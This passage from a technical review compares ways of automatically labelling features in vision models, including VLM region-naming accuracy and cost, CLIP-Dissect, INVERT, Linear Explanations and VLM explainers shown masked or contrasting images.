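| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | 15 | 81.0 | 41.5 | 19.3 | 29.0 | 41.5 |
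| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 21 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 43.7 | 48.1 |

The object accuracy range of 62% to 88% in the paper's abstract is for PASCAL-Part and doesn't cover ADE20K, where the best model named barely a quarter of the objects. The table omits object scores for LIP because its only object class is person, so a program that always answered "person" would score 100%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 97.1% on LIP, less than the much smaller Gemma 3, which scored 99.9%.

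On PASCAL-Part and LIP, parts are much harder to name than whole objects, possibly because VLMs sometimes name parts they have memorised from text instead of the parts in the picture, a problem *PARTONOMY* (2025) describes in multimodal models. On ADE20K, whole objects are harder to name than parts, perhaps because the dataset has more than 1,500 kinds of object and about 330 kinds of part.

The models also fail in different ways. On PASCAL-Part parts, LLaVA answered "unknown" 29% of the time and Gemma 3 only 0.35%. Another 3.8% of Gemma's answers were off the list or in the wrong format, which leaves about 58% that were valid labels but wrong. For someone labelling features, "unknown" is better than a wrong label because it is easy to spot and pass to a larger model, while a wrong label looks just like a right one.

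Dividing each gain in accuracy by the extra memory gives the following, in percentage points per added gigabyte.

| Step | Added GB | PASCAL-Part objects | PASCAL-Part parts | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts | LIP parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA to Gemma | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemma to Mistral | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Mistral to Qwen | 6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

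Accuracy rises steeply with size up to 8 GB and more slowly after that. Between 8 and 21 GB, each extra gigabyte adds an average of 0.7 points for PASCAL-Part objects and 1.0 for parts. Mistral's extra 7 GB add little and Qwen's further 6 GB add more, so the slowdown may have as much to do with Mistral as with size. The four models come from different developers and differ in design and training data. LLaVA 1.6 is more than a year older than the others, so some of the gain up to 8 GB probably reflects progress between model generations.

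The memory figures also need some correction, because they look like file sizes rather than measurements of memory in use. Ollama, the program in which the researchers ran the models, lists 21 GB as the download size of Qwen2.5-VL 32B. A third-party site, Ollama Explorer, identifies that download as a compressed version with about 4 bits per parameter and lists its minimum memory as 26.2 GB. At the usual 16 bits, 32 billion parameters would take 64 GB. Gemma's 8 GB also implies compression, since Google's figures, as reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, are 24 GB at 16 bits and 6.6 GB at 4 bits. The University of Virginia's *vlm guide* (2026) gives a minimum of about 6 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with a 4.7 GB file. It would therefore be sensible to allow at least a quarter more memory than the table lists when choosing a GPU. The uncompressed models might also score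 somewhat higher.

Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues report no run times. PhotoPrism's *Vision Model Comparison* (2026), from the makers of the photo-management program, gives a rough guide. It reports times for several open models run in Ollama on a GPU with 8 GB of memory. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL typically took 2.7 seconds to list labels for a photograph. At that speed, labelling all 633,535 regions once would take about 20 days, although one-word answers should be quicker.

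### Enlarging the crop

Before the main test, Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tried three ways of presenting a part, using Qwen2.5-VL 32B and 7,847 parts from 500 PASCAL-Part photographs. With tight crops at their original size, the model named 44.2% of the parts correctly. Resizing the crops to 256 by 256 pixels raised this to 46.1%, and 512 by 512 raised it to 51.0%. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 5.3% to 3.1%.

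The total gain of 6.8 points doesn't require a larger model. Moving from Mistral to Qwen gained 9.6 points on parts and took 6 GB more. Bigger crops can take more compute, because many VLMs turn a larger picture into more tokens, but they don't make the model larger.

It is less clear why enlarging the crops helps. The paper's explanation is that low resolution blurs outlines and textures. This is consistent with the difference between 256 and 512 pixels, but it doesn't explain why the unresized crops did worst, since enlarging a small crop adds no detail. Perhaps the vision encoder represents a small part better when the part covers more patches.

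Accuracy also depends on what surrounds the region. *WOW-Seg* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that its developers trained specifically to name regions. In one version, they painted everything outside the region white before encoding the picture. In another, they encoded the crop with its background and then kept only the tokens inside the region. The second version scored 2.2 points higher on LVIS, which has over 1,200 kinds of object, and 3.5 points higher on PACO, which includes object parts. Labelling methods that black out the patches where a feature is inactive may lose some accuracy in the same way.

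### Why ADE20K scores are so low

ADE20K has far more labels than PASCAL-Part, and the model answers freely instead of choosing from a list, so the study can't separate the effects of these two changes. Keeping the list might have been possible, at least for Qwen2.5-VL. Three thousand short labels come to perhaps 10,000 tokens, and Ollama gives the model's limit as 125,000, though processing such a list for every region would take a lot of computation.

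Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of getting a class name from a model, using 31,250 whole ImageNet photographs. In the first, the prompt listed all 1,000 class names. In the second, the model answered freely and they mapped its answer to the nearest class by text embedding. In the third, the prompt included the list and they mapped only the answers that weren't on it. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched ImageNet's original labels.

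| Model | Parameters (billions) | List | List, stray answers mapped | Free answer, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

Free answers lowered accuracy by about 5 points for two of the models and raised it for the other two. If the effect is similar for image regions and whole photographs, the switch to free answers accounts for little of Qwen2.5-VL's fall from 88.6% to 26.6%. The 0.60 threshold doesn't explain the fall either, since only 6.6% of Qwen's answers for ADE20K objects were "unknown".

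The number of alternatives seems to matter far more. In a smaller test with 625 photographs, GPT-4o chose the right class 99.6% of the time when the three other options were random, 90.7% when they were easy to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose among all 1,000 classes. Choosing from a list of 20 objects, as in PASCAL-Part, is closer to the easiest of these tests than to the hardest.

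Some apparent errors are also due to faults in the reference labels. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the photographs and accepted any class that was present, which raised Qwen3-VL's score from 68.7% to 76.7%. Part of that gain is artificial because they counted every answer as correct for the 4% of photographs that showed none of the classes. Still, exact matching against a single ADE20K label probably understates how often a VLM gives a usable name.

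A large VLM may not be the best tool for choosing from a fixed list of labels. SigLIP, with an image network of about 400 million parameters, scored 82.4% on the same photographs, almost 14 points higher than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

### Newer open models

Nobody seems to have published results for Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 or other recent open models on the region-naming test of Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues. The nearest evidence, from related tasks, suggests that size matters less within a model family than the first table implies.

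*GroundAnything* (2026) includes results for the reverse task, in which a model is given a name and must draw boxes around the matching objects. On LVIS, the Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters had overall F1 scores of 44.7, 49.9, 48.8 and 49.0, so the two largest models did no better than the 4-billion-parameter one. In PhotoPrism's test, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both named the main subject and its setting in 75% of photographs, but the smaller one took 2.4 seconds per photograph and the larger one 5.2. Asking for a specific number of labels raised both to 97% and roughly doubled the time. These percentages are very rough, because the test used only 16 photographs and did not penalise wrong extra labels.

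Training a model on image regions can make up for its smaller size. On LVIS, WOW-Seg scored 82.4 on semantic IoU, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true names. VP-SPHINX, an older region-naming model with 13 billion parameters, scored 62.9. WOW-Seg had an advantage because its training data included LVIS. On a new collection with 7,662 categories, built by WOW-Seg's developers, WOW-Seg scored 44.8 and VP-SPHINX scored 17.5. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) also trained a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to find the whole object first and then the part within it. This model located parts better than 7-billion-parameter models did.

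### From naming a region to labelling a feature

Each region in these tests has one correct name, and the model is given the region's exact location. Labelling a feature is harder because the explainer must find what several images have in common, which may be a texture, a colour or a kind of scene instead of an object. Nguyen, Juvekar and colleagues (2024) note in *Calico* that VLMs struggle to compare regions across images, especially when the regions are parts of objects.

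In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of example images affects label quality. They gave GPT-4.1 examples of images that do and don't activate an SAE feature, asked for a label, and scored it by detection F1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On computer-generated faces, labels from a single example had an F1 of 48.2%, no better than guessing, which gives 50% on their balanced sets. With 24 examples, F1 rose to 60.9%, and an open model with 8 billion parameters came within a point of that. A model that can name one picture correctly may therefore still produce a useless feature label from a single example.

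Limited vocabulary may also reduce accuracy on specialist subjects. In *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the output of Gemma 4's vision encoder identified plant species with an F1 of 0.78. The researchers conclude that the encoder is not the main bottleneck and that the language model may lack the terms for what is in the picture. They caution that results from a trained classifier and a VLM answering freely are not directly comparable.

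Even perfect naming can produce a wrong label if the images are misleading. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for weakly stained tissue in microscope slides, which may respond most strongly to slides with no tissue. An explainer that was given only those slides and named them correctly would label the feature "empty slide".

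## Matching features to a fixed list of words: CLIP-Dissect and its successors

CLIP can match images with words, so choosing a label from a fixed list doesn't require a VLM. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses this matching to label features. It needs the subject model, a probing set of images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. The images need no annotations, and the list doesn't have to match them.

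### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

CLIP first turns the images and words into vectors. If $u_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for word $j$, their product $P_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ measures how well the two match. The products form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word. The method then converts each row into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(t_j\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{aP_{im}}}$$

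Here $t_j$ is the word, $x_i$ is the image, and $a$, set to 10, controls how far the best matches stand out from the rest.

Next, the researcher runs the same images through the subject model and records each feature's average activation on each image. The method compares each feature's list of activations with every word's column in the matrix and labels the feature with the word whose column is most similar.

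"Similar" could mean several things. Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions and prefer soft weighted pointwise mutual information, or SoftWPMI. It assumes that some set of images shows the feature's concept, but that nobody knows how large the set is. Each image therefore gets a probability $m_i$ of belonging to it. This is 0.998 for the image that activates the feature most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The score of word $t$ is

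$$\sum_i \log\big(1+m_i\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

An image with $m_i=0$ adds nothing to the sum, and one with $m_i=1$ adds $\log p(t\mid x_i)$. The sum is the logarithm of a product, and $p(t)$ is the average of that product over all neurons in the layer. Subtracting $\lambda\log p(t)$, with $\lambda=1$, penalises words that fit most neurons, much as MILAN penalises vague phrases. MILAN needs trained models to estimate its two terms, while CLIP-Dissect calculates both from the matrix.

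This example uses four images, three words and feature 3,107, which fires on dog snouts. The values of $m_i$ are simplified, and the last three columns give CLIP's probabilities.

| Image | Activation | $m_i$ | dog | outdoors | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face in a garden | 8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dog running on a beach | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mountain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
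| Car on a road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For "dog", the garden photograph contributes a factor of 0.4 and the beach photograph a factor of $1+0.5\times(0.4-1)=0.7$. The other two images don't affect the product, which is 0.28. If the average product for "dog" over the whole layer is 0.07, the score is $\log(0.28/0.07)=\log 4$.

| Word | Product for this feature | Layer average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
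| dog | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| outdoors | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| car | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

Without the second term, "outdoors" would win. It loses because it fits the average neuron in the layer just as well.

### Accuracy

With the class names as its word list, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 95% of the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Plain cosine similarity between the activations and the word's column got only 15.9% right. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron much.

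On 267 output neurons of a scene classifier, the method named 58% correctly and Network Dissection named 44%. Both used Broden's images and concepts, but only Network Dissection had access to the annotations.

The choice of probing images matters more. When the researchers replaced the ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, accuracy on the ImageNet classifier fell from 95% to 46%. Although CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP and the classifier picked up some of the same visual traits. A method that describes the top images would probably have labelled that neuron "dolphin".

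Hidden neurons are harder. Two raters looked at the ten most activating images for each of 500 random neurons and judged whether the label fitted, with half a point for a partial fit, and the average was 0.655. This kind of test can't detect labels that are too broad, so the true figure may be lower. A low SoftWPMI score is some indication of a bad label, and is available without extra computation. Neurons that scored above a cut-off had an average rating of 0.75, and those below it averaged 0.53.

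Some errors arise because CLIP compares words with the whole image. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It also missed a neuron that fires on white backgrounds. The method averages each neuron's activation over the image, which discards where the neuron fires, so it can't distinguish a pattern from the object that usually has it.

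### Run time and the cost of one more feature

Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on a Tesla P100, a GPU from 2016. Each method labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50. These layers have 3,904 neurons in total, based on the network's standard layer sizes, and the averages in the last column use that total.

| Method | Run time | Seconds per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 |
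| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours | over 3.7 |
| Compositional Explanations | well over 14 hours | over 12.9 |

Compositional Explanations extends Network Dissection by searching for logical combinations of Broden's concepts. MILAN's run time covers only labelling, not training or the 500 hours annotators spent writing descriptions.

The 0.06-second figure probably overstates the time CLIP-Dissect needs for one more neuron, since most of the work is done only once. For 50,000 images, 20,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers, filling the image-word matrix takes about 2 trillion operations, less than Gemma 3's vision encoder needs for a single picture. Encoding the images takes much more computation, but is also done only once. Each new feature then requires finding its top 100 images and summing 100 terms for each word, or 2 million terms in total. The 8,192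 features of the Gemma 3 SAE would require about 16 billion terms, so choosing words for the entire SAE would take less computation than encoding one more picture with Gemma 3.

The researcher still has to record the activations. A new layer or a new subject model requires another pass over the probing set, but the CLIP matrix stays the same.

### INVERT: logical combinations of annotated concepts

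A single word can't describe a neuron that fires on two unrelated things. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which builds labels by combining annotated concepts with AND, OR and NOT. INVERT searches for the formula with the highest AUC, counting images that satisfy the formula as 1 and all others as 0. It defines AUC as CoSy does, but uses annotated photographs instead of generated pictures.

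Trying every formula would take too long, so INVERT uses a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step. With $k$ concepts, it first scores each concept and its negation and keeps the best $B$. It then joins each of these to every concept and every negation, once with AND and once with OR, which gives $4Bk$ new formulas. It keeps the best $B$ again and repeats until the formulas reach the chosen length.

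For ImageNet, INVERT used the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, such as "truck". With $B=3$, each extra step tests 17,676 formulas, and a search up to length three tests about 38,000. Once the images are sorted by activation, each formula takes at most one addition per image, or around 2 billion operations per neuron for 50,000 images. That is roughly a thousand times CLIP-Dissect's 2 million terms, but less than a thousandth of the number Gemma 3's encoder performs for one picture.

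Bykov and colleagues timed INVERT on 2,048 neurons of an object detector, using one Tesla V100S GPU. They plotted the run times in hours but didn't list the numbers. INVERT was faster than Compositional Explanations because it handles one yes-or-no value per image and concept, while Compositional Explanations compares whole pixel masks. INVERT doesn't need those masks, but someone must still annotate every image.

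INVERT chose the correct class for 73%, 82% and 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, while Network Dissection did so for about 19%. This comparison favours INVERT because Network Dissection relies on where a neuron fires, and these neurons give only a single number per image. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have locations, INVERT got 99% and 95% right, and Network Dissection got 95% right on both.

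AUC hardly penalises narrow labels, and Bykov and colleagues found that the formula with the highest AUC was usually a single class that covered very few images. They therefore set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one neuron in ResNet18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the search returned a formula for public transport or motor vehicles, but not cars, with an AUC of 0.82. The user has to decide how broad the label should be, with little guidance from AUC.

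Longer formulas can make the problem worse. In a late layer of a scene classifier, using two concepts instead of one raised INVERT's mean AUC from 0.90 to 0.997, but overlap with annotated areas (IoU) fell from 0.006 to 0.002. This is probably because joining two concepts with AND can pick out a handful of images that all happen to activate the neuron. Network Dissection's labels had a mean IoU of 0.058 and an AUC of 0.84.

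INVERT's annotations don't seem to give it an advantage over CLIP-Dissect's word list. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran both on 100 neurons from each of six networks, with INVERT limited to single concepts. The mean AUC on generated pictures was 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT, and their mean correlations were equal.

### Linear Explanations: a weighted sum of concepts

CLIP-Dissect uses each neuron's top 100 images, but those may reflect only a small part of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the top 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, even though a top-100 image mattered nearly eight times as much as an average one. The top tenth of images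 accounted for 31% of the effect, and the top half for 77%.

Weak activations can also differ in meaning from strong ones. One neuron in the study fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs, so methods that use only the top-activating images miss the dogs.

A linear explanation predicts the activation on image $x$ as a weighted sum:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p(c_i\mid x)$$

Here $c_i$ is a concept, $w_i$ is its weight, and $p(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows it. For example, CLIP-Dissect labels one neuron "lobster". The neuron's linear explanation is 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44, where 0.44 is a constant. If a photograph shows seafood with probability 0.8 and a crustacean with probability 0.9, the predicted activation is about 7.1. If it shows only a trumpet, with a probability of 0.9 for "wind instrument", the predicted activation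 is about 3.6. The linear explanation therefore also includes the neuron's weaker response to wind instruments.

The probabilities can come from annotations or from SigLIP. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities for each image must add up to 1, so a higher probability for one word leaves less for the others. Linear Explanations gives each concept a separate probability, since an image can show many things at once. It tuned the conversion from SigLIP's similarities to probabilities to match ImageNet's annotations.

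Finding the weights takes two stages. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities, now with one row per concept, and $q$ the neuron's activations. The first stage minimises

$$\lVert w^{\top}P-q^{\top}\rVert_2^2+\gamma\left(0.005\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2+0.99\,\lVert w\rVert_1\right)$$

The first part is the squared prediction error over all the training images. The second part, scaled by $\gamma$, penalises large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. This still leaves too many concepts for a readable label, so the second stage builds a short list. It tries the ten concepts with the largest weights, adds the one that improves the prediction most, and repeats. It stops at ten concepts, or sooner if the best addition raises the correlation on separate validation images by no more than 0.02. The explanations for ResNet-50's last hidden layer had 4.7 concepts on average.

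This fitting takes about 4 seconds per neuron on a Tesla V100 GPU, plus about 30 minutes for a one-time SigLIP pass over the probing set. A layer of 2,048 neurons therefore takes nearly three hours, including the SigLIP pass. The time per neuron is at least 60 times CLIP-Dissect's average, which was measured on an older GPU.

The extra time clearly improved the correlation score. The following mean correlations are for neurons near the end of each network, measured on held-out images with a different SigLIP model making the predictions.

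| Subject model | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, annotations | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Linear Explanations probably does better than CLIP-Dissect partly because it uses several concepts where CLIP-Dissect uses one. That can't be the whole reason, because its explanations for ViT-B/16 averaged only 1.8 concepts and still doubled the correlation. Another reason is that it uses related models to write and score the explanations. Scoring them with CLIP instead of SigLIP lowered the correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

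These correlations are much higher than those of Zaigrajew and colleagues, who found a mean of 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect on the same layer of a ResNet-50. Their scores are probably lower because they used SigLIP's raw similarities, which vary even among images unrelated to the label, while tuned probabilities stay close to zero on such images. Correlation scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers turn labels into predictions in the same way.

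Even the best explanations leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's activations with those predicted from its explanation and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. The researchers believe much of the gap exists because many neurons have no simple explanation, and they suggest applying the method to SAE features.

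### When the right word is missing

The main objection to all three methods is that they can only use concepts from the list. In work by Bykov and colleagues, INVERT labelled a neuron in ResNet18 "African chameleon". Earlier research had shown that ImageNet classifiers react to Chinese watermarks, so the team added 50 photographs with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, labelled as such. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, and the neuron turned out to be one of the three most important for the class "carton". The team found the right label because they already suspected it, and they could not have told from the label "African chameleon" alone that a better concept was missing.

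Bai and colleagues argue that single words are also too simple for many neurons in middle layers. Their own system writes captions for a neuron's top images and summarises them. To test their claim, they replaced the captions with the closest match from CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words. For output neurons, the labels' average similarity to the class names fell only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.447. These neurons are an easy case for a word list because their concepts already have names. Bai and colleagues report that labels for middle layers became much less expressive, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement.

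The usual reply is that the list can be very long, since CLIP-Dissect accepts any text and each new entry adds little computation. A million phrases would require computing 100 million terms per feature, which is still a tiny fraction of the work of encoding one picture with Gemma 3. The full matrix for 50,000 images would fill 200 gigabytes, so a program would have to process it in pieces, but only once. A language model could write the phrases, including the parts, textures and combinations that a list of common words lacks.

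Longer lists help up to a point, but having the right words matters far more. The average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the class names of ResNet-50's output neurons rose from 0.42 with 3,000 common words to 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. With the list of 1,000 class names, it reached 0.97. Linear Explanations showed the same pattern on hidden neurons, where 8,438 chosen concepts gave a correlation of 0.38 and the 20,000 common words gave 0.36. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the longer list was noisier and lacked some precise terms.

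A language model could supply more precise terms, but if it writes the list in advance, it does so without evidence of what the features respond to. Giving it a feature's responses to earlier suggestions can improve later ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that labels proposed this way beat the starting list for 25% of neurons on average. A longer list doesn't help when CLIP matches the wrong word. For example, CLIP-Dissect chose "zebra" even though the 20,000-word list included "stripes".

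## Showing a VLM the images that activate a feature most

A VLM can label a feature after being shown example images, so its label doesn't have to come from a word list written in advance. In the simplest method, the researcher takes the images that activate the feature most, marks where the feature is active in each one, and asks the VLM what the marked regions have in common.

### A large VLM labels a smaller one

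Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply this method to SAE features on a large scale, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. The SAE was trained on a late layer of the VLM's language model, which processes both image patches and words. LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with 72 billion parameters, wrote the labels.

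The probing set had 46,684 images of 576 patches each. Storing every feature's activation on every patch would take 3.5 trillion numbers. But at most 256 features are active on any patch, so the researchers could store only those activations, about 6.9 billion in total. For each feature, they averaged the activations over the patches of each image and took the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out the patches where the feature was weak or inactive and sent the five images to the explainer together. They prompted it for a short description of the visible regions and allowed it to answer that it couldn't produce one.

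Zhang and colleagues give no computing time for this step. If each image takes 700 tokens and the text another 500, one call to a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 580 trillion operations by the usual rule of thumb. Zhang and colleagues report results for 5,000 features, less than 4% of the total, citing limited computation and storage.

A small language model shortened each label to a few words, such as "train tracks", and a segmentation model outlined whatever matched those words in the five images. The label's score is the overlap (IoU) between the outlined areas and the patches where the feature was active. The table also gives CLIP similarity, multiplied by 100.

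| Type of label | IoU, top images | IoU, random images | CLIP, top images | CLIP, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

Random images are an easy baseline to beat, because a feature that is inactive on an image has no active area for the outline to overlap. The scores on the top images are also too high, because the explainer saw the same five images. However, some labels with a low IoU still described the active region correctly, and the segmentation model may be bad at outlining a colour.

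Human judgement is probably more informative here. Two experts checked each of 60 labels against the highlighted regions, and 75% of their verdicts were positive. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 cases, which suggests that a VLM accepts labels more readily than experts do.

### Masks and heatmaps

Unmarked images don't show the explainer which part of the picture activates the feature. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, show a neuron whose top images are all of indoor scenes. Given the plain photographs, GPT-4o labelled it "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When the researchers darkened each patch according to how weakly it activated the neuron, GPT-4o's label was "things related to lamps". They support masking with examples like this one and don't report scores with and without it.

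Xu and colleagues labelled single neurons, without an SAE, in the language-model part of two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5 (352,256 neurons) and InternVL 2.5 (458,752). Using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions, they sorted the neurons into those that respond to image patches, to words, to both or to neither. Only about 5% of LLaVA's neurons were clearly visual. GPT-4o then labelled neurons, using five samples for each, and the researchers scored 800 neurons of each responsive type. They don't state the cost.

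For visual neurons, a segmentation model marks the image patches that match the label, and the score is the correlation between those marks and the neuron's real activations. The test uses five other images from the 20 that activate the neuron most. The mean score was 0.16 for LLaVA and 0.15 for InternVL. These scores are low, but the test is hard for two reasons. All the test images activate the neuron strongly, so the score depends on how well the label picks out where in each image the neuron fires. Each mark is also either on or off, while activations vary in strength.

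Heatmaps are the other common way to mark an image. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied how a VLM built on Llama 3.1 8B represents spatial relations such as "left of". For each selected feature, they sent up to five top samples to GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, which returned a one-sentence description in a single call. GPT-4o mini then judged whether held-out top samples and random samples matched the description, and the researchers used these judgements to calculate an F1 score. In early results, heatmaps typically added about 0.2 to F1. The example labels in the paper score 0.7 or 0.8.

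It's hard to know how much of that gain came from better labels, because the judge also received the heatmaps, which may have made checking easier. The heatmaps show where certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were focused, rather than the feature's own activations. Naghashyar and colleagues picked the heads that contributed most to the feature.

That choice also affects how much compute is needed. The recording step already produces the feature's own activations, so mapping them takes almost no extra compute, and drawing the map on the image adds no tokens. Finding the important heads takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the subject model for every sample.

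### Text beside the image

Features in a VLM's language model can respond to words as well as pictures, so a label based only on pictures may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that responds to chairs in images. When they set it to a high value and asked the model for a story, the model wrote one about a chairman.

When a neuron responds to both an image and its description, Xu and colleagues therefore give GPT-4o the description as well, with an activation from 0 to 10 written after each word. They tried replacing the darkened image with a similar list, in which numbered codes stood for pieces of the image, but GPT-4o couldn't learn what the codes meant from a few examples. The written activations make the text several times longer, so a long description may take as many tokens as an image.

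Text can also mislead the explainer. The samples in the study of spatial relations include a question about the image. A feature that fires on the word "left" in the question could look like one that detects objects on the left. To rule this out, Naghashyar and colleagues replaced the questions with neutral requests, such as one for the positions of objects, and discarded the features that stopped firing. This check takes more runs of the subject model but no extra calls to the explainer.

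### How many images and how many calls

All three studies show the explainer about five samples, which keeps the cost down but makes a second meaning easy to miss. Suppose a polysemantic neuron fires strongly on dog faces and cupcakes, and a quarter of its strongly activating images show cupcakes. Five images picked at random from these would include no cupcake 24% of the time. With nine images the risk is 8%, and with 15 it is 1%.

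Skipping ranks when choosing the images may help at no extra cost. Xu and colleagues use the images ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, which makes it less likely that all five are near-copies of one another.

More images won't help if the prompt asks only for what they all have in common. If the images show dog faces and cupcakes, the VLM has to give a vague label such as "round objects" or no label at all. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used allows the VLM to give no label, while the one in the study of spatial relations requires a specific description without hedging. Requiring an answer gives every feature a label, but some of those labels will be guesses.

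Putting all the images in one call and asking for everything at once is cheapest. Bai and colleagues instead caption each image separately and then summarise the captions. Their method processes the same number of images but repeats the instructions for each one, and the VLM never receives two images together.

Worked examples in the prompt also add to the cost. Xu and colleagues include eight in every call, with labels for other neurons. These examples are the same for every neuron, so a server that stores its computation for the repeated start of a prompt can avoid most of the extra work. The single GPT-4o mini call per feature covers only the description, and validating the label takes two more rounds of calls.

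### Adding similar images that don't activate the feature

Even good marks can leave several labels possible. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add evidence of what the feature ignores. For each top image $x_k^+$, they look for a partner in the probing set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$x_k^-=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{X},\;a(x)<\mu}\;\phi(x_k^+)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is CLIP's unit-length vector for image $x$, $a(x)$ is the feature's activation on $x$, and $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation over the probing set. The partner is the most similar image that activates the feature less than average. For a photograph of a dog facing the camera on a lawn, the partner might show another dog from behind, also on a lawn. "Dog", "pet" and "grass" fit both photographs, but "snout" fits only the first.

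An earlier method, FALCON (2023), also used such pairs. It deleted any candidate concept that appeared in the contrasting images, which can remove a partly correct label. Bouanani and colleagues instead show both sets to a VLM.

The test used the 200 features with the highest average activation in an SAE trained on CLIP's output. For each feature, the VLM received the top nine images in one three-by-three grid and their nine partners in another. It had to name three concepts, of at most four words each, that were present in every image in the first grid and absent from the second. The explainers were InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, two generations of an open VLM, each in versions with 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters.

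The contrasting images made the labels more specific. Average length rose from 10.7 to 13.1 characters, and the average number of distinct labels among the 600 rose from 390 to 529. For one feature, the top images showed women in various settings and the contrasting images showed mostly men. The labels described things like human activity when the VLM was given only the grid of top images, but consistently named women when it was given both grids.

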